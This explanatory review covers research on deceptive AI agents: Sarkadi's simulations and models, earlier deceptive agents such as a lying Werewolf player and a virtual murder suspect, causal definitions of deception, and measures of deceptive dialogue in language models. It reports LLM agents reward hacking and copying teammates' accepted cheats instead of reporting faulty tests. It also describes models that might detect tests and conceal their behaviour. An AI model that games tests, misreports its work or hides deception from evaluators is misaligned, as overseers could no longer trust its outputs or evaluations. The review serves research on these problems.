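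An earlier model produced a similar collapse through a different mechanism. In *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016) simulated agents that use reputation to decide whom to help. Deceptive reports made reputations incoherent, and cooperation broke down.

Separate interrogators help little. Working alongside pool-punishers, they reduce deceivers from about 30% to 21%, but open defectors rise from 32% to 38%. Interrogators never exceed about 5% of the population in either game.

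Sarkadi and colleagues had predicted that each of the four arrangements with interrogation would restore cooperation at both strengths of learning. Only one of these eight predictions held, the one for peer-punishing hybrids under strong learning. According to the abstract, decentralised, case-by-case institutions that deal with both defection and deception can re-establish cooperation. The abstract omits the condition of strong learning, but the paper's discussion includes it.

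### Why a small difference in learning matters

The fall in cooperation from 77% to 28% is surprising because s = 1000 is already so close to perfect imitation. The payoff formulas may explain it, if agents in the simulation copy strategies as they do in the baseline model.

In a population made up entirely of peer-punishing hybrids, a defector or deceiver earns less than the hybrids and soon disappears. An ordinary cooperator is a greater threat because it earns almost as much as they do. It loses 0.5 to a tax, while each hybrid loses 0.5 by questioning it. These losses cancel out, so the hybrids stay ahead only through their shares of the cooperator's tax, worth about 0.0002 each after scaling.

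Under strong learning, even that difference is enough to make the cooperator always switch back. At s = 1000, the choice is nearly random, favouring the hybrids by about 55 to 45. If one hybrid copies the cooperator, the other hybrids have two agents to question and earn less than the cooperators. Ordinary cooperators then take over, few agents are left to punish anyone, and free-riders return.

On this account, the paper's main positive result depends on two parameters that happen to have the same value. If the tax were 0.49 instead of 0.5, a lone cooperator would earn slightly more than the hybrids, and strong learning would help it spread. Sarkadi and colleagues found that raising the tax favours these hybrids, as the formulas imply.

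### Parameters and p-values

Most of the parameters come from earlier models, and Sarkadi and colleagues did not estimate any of them from observed deception. They lowered the payoff for staying out from 1 to 0.3 to encourage participation, and tested how some of the new parameters affected the results. As skill approaches its maximum, deception takes over even against the peer-punishing hybrids, as expected from the cost formula. Heavier penalties reduce the number of deceivers wherever interrogators or hybrids are present, but they increase overall cooperation only in the two hybrid games. With the pool-punishing hybrids, cooperation begins to recover only when the penalty exceeds 800, a thousand times its standard value.

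Sarkadi and colleagues suggest calibrating the model with data on how often people lie. These data show that a few people tell most of the lies. All deceivers in the simulation have the same skill, so the model would need some changes to reproduce that pattern.

The paper reports p-values below 0.01 for differences in payoffs between strategies and between games. These are weak evidence for anything outside the simulation, because a researcher can make almost any real difference between simulated conditions statistically significant by running the program more times, and the tests don't check whether the assumptions are right. The tests also require independent runs, but each run starts where the previous one ended. The size and spread of the effects are more informative. Under strong learning, peer-punishing hybrids average 74% of the population with a standard deviation of 28 percentage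 points, so the results vary a lot between runs.

### From the simulation to misinformation

Sarkadi and colleagues call the study a proof of principle, but they use it to recommend against centralised regulation of public knowledge and in favour of systems in which participants investigate one another. One of their examples is Silk Road, an online drug market whose users checked sellers' past claims and could earn rewards for exposing bad ones. Another is WT.Social, a social network from Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales that encourages users to take down material that breaks its rules. They name Facebook and Instagram as centrally regulated platforms where deception easily emerges.

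The case against centralisation depends heavily on how the model funds enforcement. Pool-punishers pay 0.7 each time they take part, while the tax on an ordinary cooperator is only 0.02 after scaling, so cooperators earn more than the agents that protect them. Sigmund and colleagues had already shown that pool punishment prevails when cooperators are fined for failing to support the punishment fund, and that peer punishment prevails otherwise. Sarkadi and colleagues left such fines out, so their model favoured decentralised enforcement from the start.

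Experiments with people do not clearly favour peer punishment either. *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) found that decentralised peer punishment failed to overcome free-riding, while groups sustained cooperation when members could voluntarily transfer their power to punish to others. In *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, participants who could punish one another sometimes punished people who had contributed more than average. Central authorities did not do this, although centralisation did not increase cooperation. The simulated agents never punish a contributor, so the model leaves out one of the main risks of peer punishment.

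The model also simplifies misinformation. A deceiver's false information, like a defector's silence, neither adds to the pool nor takes anything from it. False medical advice can leave people worse off than no advice, so in this respect the model probably understates the harm. Questioning an honest agent lowers only the interrogator's payoff. The paper discusses false suspicion, citing Othello's misreading of Desdemona's distress, but no interrogator in the simulation can make that mistake.

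### Copying among AI agents

In 2021, Sarkadi and colleagues could only assume that artificial agents would copy successful strategies. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 language-model agents to test how they respond to one another's cheating. The cheating was reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. This is not the same as deception as McBurney and Sarkadi define it, because the experiments did not test whether an agent intended anyone to believe something false. Teammates could also see the cheats, so the cheating agents were more like open defectors than deceivers.

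Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When agents could read a record of their teammates' work, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

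This partly supports the copying rule, since agents were more likely to copy a cheat that had visibly succeeded. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But success was not the only influence. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. One of Vaid's explanations is that the record showed agents how to cheat. This could not happen in the 2021 simulation, because its agents can already use every strategy and only need a reason to switch.

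Unlike the simulated agents, these agents also differed in how they responded to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing one. A population simulation with a single copying rule for all its agents could not represent this difference.

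Vaid also studied how cheating spreads through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, not labelled as accepted or rejected. One agent in each network was designed to cheat. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% when they posted warnings. In the 2021 simulation, agents can fine free-riders but cannot warn one another about them. They also keep a strategy until they copy another or switch at random, whereas all 3,055 agents in Vaid's networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

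## Deceptive AI as a subject in multi-agent research

The phrase "first full computational treatment" comes from Sarkadi's biography at King's and from a project description on the website of his research group, HIDE Lab. Other researchers had been programming deceptive agents for almost two decades when he began his doctorate, and some of those agents could do things that Donald cannot. It is more accurate to credit the project with organising the subject, through two workshops and a book, than with starting it.

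### Deceptive agents before the King's project

Cristiano Castelfranchi and two colleagues presented GOLEM at a 1998 workshop on deception, fraud and trust in agent societies, part of a conference on autonomous agents. GOLEM simulates agents that want to build different structures from the same set of blocks. The agents can ask one another for help and may deceive one another about their abilities, goals or character. Castelfranchi and Tan later edited the twelve-chapter book *Trust and Deception in Virtual Societies* (2001). According to Sarkadi's *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they held that agents need a theory of both trust and deception to judge whom to rely on.

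Researchers mostly took up the first half of that programme, which concerned trust. In January 2022 Sarkadi searched for AI publications since 2000 and found 10,493 with "trust" in the title or abstract and 1,480 with "deception".

By 2003 de Rosis, Castelfranchi and others had written a program that used probabilities to choose what to claim. To make a hearer doubt that it had rained, the program could say that the floor outside was dry. Its main limitation, according to Dias, Aylett and colleagues (2013) in *The Great Deceivers*, was that it assumed the hearer had the same beliefs and rules of reasoning as the program itself.

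Dias and colleagues gave their agents explicit models of what other agents believe, and tested them in Werewolf, a party game. One of five players is secretly the werewolf, and the other four try to identify it by accusing one another. One version of the werewolf could represent what each opponent believed. A more elaborate version could also represent what an opponent thought the werewolf believed, and it tried to avoid attention by accusing players whom that opponent already suspected. The simpler werewolf lost all ten of its games, while the elaborate one won two of ten and lasted 0.6 turns longer on average. Sixty people then each watched a recording of one version or the other, and rated the elaborate werewolf as the more intelligent liar. Each group saw only one game, so the ratings may partly reflect which games the researchers picked.

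Rato, Ravenet and colleagues presented a virtual murder suspect in *Strategically Misleading the User*, a paper at the 2017 International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), the main conference in this field. The suspect's memory is a list of events, each marked with how compromising it would be to reveal. If an interrogator asks who was with the suspect before the murder, and the true answer is the murderer, the program copies the event and replaces the murderer in the copy with a less incriminating companion. The program also records what each interrogator already knows, so that later answers fit the false story.

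Both designs go beyond the 2019 model in some respects. Donald cannot represent what Ivan thinks of him, and he answers only one question, whereas the suspect has to get through a whole interrogation. But Donald has a record of the inferences that Ivan in particular would make, while the werewolf assumes that everyone reasons by the same rules as it does. Donald also estimates his chance of success before he speaks.

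In his 2024 paper, Sarkadi calls the 2019 model the first attempt in multi-agent research to combine three psychological theories of deception in working agents that have a theory of mind. This narrower claim is much easier to defend than "first full computational treatment". He also says that the field still has no computational theory that fully explains the role of deception in societies of people and machines. His table of previous research includes the virtual suspect but omits the werewolf.

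### Two workshops and a book

In August 2020, as Sarkadi was finishing his doctorate, he ran a workshop on deceptive AI, DeceptECAI (2020), at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. His co-organisers were McBurney, Liz Sonenberg of the University of Melbourne, and Iyad Rahwan, his co-author on the population simulation. They opened their call for papers by stating that there was no dominant theory of deception. They asked, among other things, what kinds of machine behaviour should count as deceptive, and how to engineer agents so that people can know when and why they deceive. A year later Sarkadi organised DeceptAI (2021) with Peta Masters of Melbourne and Ben Wright of the US Naval Research Laboratory. McBurney was not an organiser that year.

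McBurney helped to edit the proceedings of both events, which Sarkadi, Wright and colleagues (2021) published with Springer as *Deceptive AI*. The editors accepted 12 of 16 submissions, so this was a small community. The opening survey, by Masters and three co-authors, sorts AI deception into five categories: imitating, obfuscating, tricking, calculating and reframing. Masters had come to the subject separately, through a 2017 paper on how an agent can choose a route that hides its destination. Other chapters include a new logic of deception by Sakama and a study of programs that impersonate social media users. Giving people who had worked on separate problems a shared venue was probably the project's most useful contribution to the field.

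The proceedings of DeceptECAI, officially the "International Workshop on Deceptive AI", call it the first. It was the first in its series, but HIDE Lab's own reading list includes two earlier events, a 2015 symposium on deceptive and counter-deceptive machines and a 2017 workshop on deceptive machines at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

### Studies that followed the thesis

Sarkadi next asked whether people would accept deceptive agents. In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) had 424 people in the United States read five stories about a deceptive secretary, marketing expert, lawyer, drug company spokesperson or government spokesperson. Some participants read about humans in these jobs and others about AI systems. The stories also varied in whether the participant benefited from the deception, was its target, or had no part in it. In one story a marketing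 machine never states anything false, but profits from customers who wrongly think that a quarter is more than a third.

Participants judged AI and human deceivers almost identically. Their ratings of how permissible the deception was differed by an estimated 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and judging by the standard error, the true difference is probably under 0.4. But they assigned about half a point less responsibility to whoever benefited when the deceiver was an AI. Participants who were more religious, or who rated their own social and economic status higher, were more tolerant of both kinds of deceiver.

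The null result is fairly informative about these stories, but the deception in them is mild, and every deceiver was doing its job for an employer or client. Castelfranchi had also described agents that deceive their own users, and Sarkadi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover large-scale malicious deception. They recruited 810 people through an online platform, and barely half passed the attention checks and finished the survey.

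A second study, *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, returns to the higher-order theory of mind that the 2019 model left out. It introduces the Evolutionary Deception Game, in which deceivers and investigators with different levels of theory of mind compete in a population. Investigators came to dominate only when they reasoned one level above the deceivers. Sarkadi calls the resulting cycle an arms race and concludes that theory of mind is both a means of deception and the defence against it. The werewolf, in that case the liar, also did better when it reasoned one level above its victims.

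*The Triangles of Dishonesty* (Sarkadi and Lewis, 2024), presented at AAMAS the following year, models how lies, bullshit and deception evolve in agent societies. The 2021 simulation had only one dishonest strategy, whereas this model applies the distinctions from the car showroom to populations.

### From King's to Lincoln

Sarkadi later became a lecturer at King's. He is now Associate Professor in AI for Defence and Security at the University of Lincoln, according to the Hybrid Intelligence and Deception (HIDE) Lab, where Masters is a co-investigator. Safe and Trusted AI, a doctoral centre that King's runs with Imperial College London, has advertised a project in the lab called *Deceptive AI & Society*, on questions such as when an AI agent may deceive and what it means for one to do so. The subject therefore has staff, students and a regular output of papers, but much of this work still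 depends on Sarkadi.

In 2026 McBurney published "Inside Deception: How to Exploit a Target" with Masters, Sarkadi and Tom Wallis. That paper, the workshop call and the models are all joint work, so they are evidence of his continuing interest but not of which positions he would defend by himself. His own contribution is clearest in supervision. He is third supervisor of a current doctorate on "The Evolution of Deception Through Emergent Communication", with Gerard Canal as primary supervisor and Sarkadi as second, according to King's College London's *Adithya Venkatadri Hulagadri* page.

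In research on emergent communication, agents develop their own signals as they learn, instead of using a language that a programmer gives them. Nobody programs an intention to deceive into these agents, so researchers have to recognise any deception some other way. In his doctoral plan, Sarkadi had been sceptical that anyone could do so from behaviour.

### The friend who drinks tea

In his 2018 paper, Sarkadi imagines someone who hates tea but drinks it every day in front of a friend to make the friend think otherwise. The friend reasonably concludes that this person likes tea, and more days of observation strengthen the mistake. If the friend knew the intention, they would interpret the same behaviour entirely differently. Sarkadi used this example to argue for using BDI agents, because the inputs and outputs of a closed system would most likely reveal nothing about its hidden goals.

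In 2024 he added evidence from psychology that people who look for behavioural cues, such as fleeting facial expressions, detect lies only slightly better than chance, and that relying on these cues makes them prone to bias.

The tea example works because the friend sees only one situation. A more suspicious friend could find out what this person orders when alone. Researchers can test a program much more thoroughly, because they can restart it and change one circumstance at a time, which is impossible with a human liar. But a program that recognises the test could behave consistently throughout, just as the tea-drinker could order tea even when alone in case someone was watching.

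Sarkadi's preferred method avoids the problem only for agents like Donald, whose desires and beliefs can be read because the researchers wrote them down. A program that has learned its behaviour from data has no such list, and it may not need one to mislead people. Heather Roff argues in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception When Your AI Learns to Lie* that agents without a theory of mind can still learn to hide resources or give false information when it helps them reach a goal.

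### Defining deception by what an agent would have done

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) proposed a definition of deception for agents of this kind. It cites the 2019 King's model and the *Deceptive AI* volume, and treats such symbolic accounts as insufficient for learning agents in general. The citation is evidence that other multi-agent researchers were reading the King's work, though they were not very distant from it, since the same doctoral centre funded Ward.

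Ward and colleagues define mental states by comparing what an agent does with what it would do in other circumstances:

- An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knows the statement is true, and would have acted differently had it known the statement was false.
- An agent intends an effect if bringing it about was the reason for its choice, so that it would have chosen differently had the effect already been secured.
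- A deceives B about a statement if A intends to influence B's decision, B believes the statement, the statement is false, and A does not believe it.

Their main example is a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which. It can defend or retreat, and its opponent then decides whether to attack. The army gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The opponent wants to attack only a weak army.

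Suppose the opponent attacks whenever the army retreats. A weak army then gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, so it defends. The opponent holds back because an army that defends is usually strong. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the opponent believes the army is strong, because it acts as it would if it knew the army was strong, and would have attacked if it had known the army was weak. The weak army would have retreated if the opponent were not going to attack in either case, so it defends in order to prevent an attack. It has therefore deceived its opponent, and this can be established without examining the internal workings of either agent.

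The same test applies to the tea-drinker. If this person would switch to coffee once the friend was already convinced, the purpose of ordering tea was to convince the friend. The definition also excludes honest mistakes, such as a tennis umpire calling a ball in when it was out.

The King's definition requires Donald to think that the conclusion he wants Ivan to reach is false, whereas Ward's deceiver only has to lack a belief in it. Under Ward's definition, a dealer who praises a car's speed without knowing whether it is fast could therefore deceive a buyer. Ward's definition also identifies beliefs by their effect on behaviour. This has the odd result that an army that always defends counts as not believing that it is strong, even when it knows it is. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions. To apply their definition, researchers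 also need to know what the agent would have done in circumstances that did not occur. They can calculate this in a small game, but for a deployed system they would have to find it out by experiment.

### Measuring false beliefs in conversations with language models

Much of the recent work on language models no longer requires deception to be intentional. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead measured its effect on the listener's beliefs. In one of their four scenarios, a model plays a seller who wants a buyer to view a house. The house is small and has no garage, but the seller calls it quite spacious. After each turn, another language model estimates what the buyer believes about each feature. Abdulhai and colleagues call the distance between those beliefs and the facts "belief misalignment".

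An earlier measure recorded only how much the buyer's beliefs changed. A seller who truthfully convinces a hopeful buyer that there is no garage would score as high as one who falsely convinces a doubtful buyer that there is one. Belief misalignment distinguishes the two cases, and it matched human judgements of deception more closely than the four existing measures that Abdulhai and colleagues tested.

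Researchers found deception in about 26% of dialogue turns across eight models, even when the prompts seemed harmless. Models trained on human feedback, a standard method for making them helpful and safe, still deceived at an average rate of 43%. Further training that penalised deception over whole conversations reduced it by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1, which are now well out of date, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. The reduction is also hard to interpret because the training targeted belief misalignment, and a model may learn to satisfy that measure without becoming more honest in other settings.

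This method can detect deception by the dealer who truthfully mentions the airbags, because the buyer ends up with a false belief about safety. It can detect misleading omissions for the same reason. But it can't distinguish a seller that plans to mislead from one that has the facts wrong, and it only works where the researchers know the truth. Its listeners are also naive by design, with no instruction to suspect anything, much like the trusting Ivan in Donald's simulations.

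*Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models*, a 2026 taxonomy, takes intention into account by separating misleading outputs that are by-products of training from those a model selects because they serve a goal. It attributes some of the field's difficulties to separate research communities using incompatible terms.

One of these divides seems to separate the King's work from other research on deceptive AI. Abdulhai and colleagues' review of earlier research cites Sakama, Caminada and Herzig's logic of dishonesty and later work by Ward, but does not discuss the King's models. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) takes its definition from research on animal signalling. It also describes an arms race in which attempts to suppress deception favour models that deceive more covertly. Sarkadi had found a similar pattern with simulated agents two years earlier.

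Sarkadi's group now also works on language models, using a looser idea of deception than the thesis did. HIDE Lab lists a 2025 study of how people perceive "banal" deception by these models. The term, from Simone Natale's work on media, covers cases in which a technology misleads people without any intention to do so.
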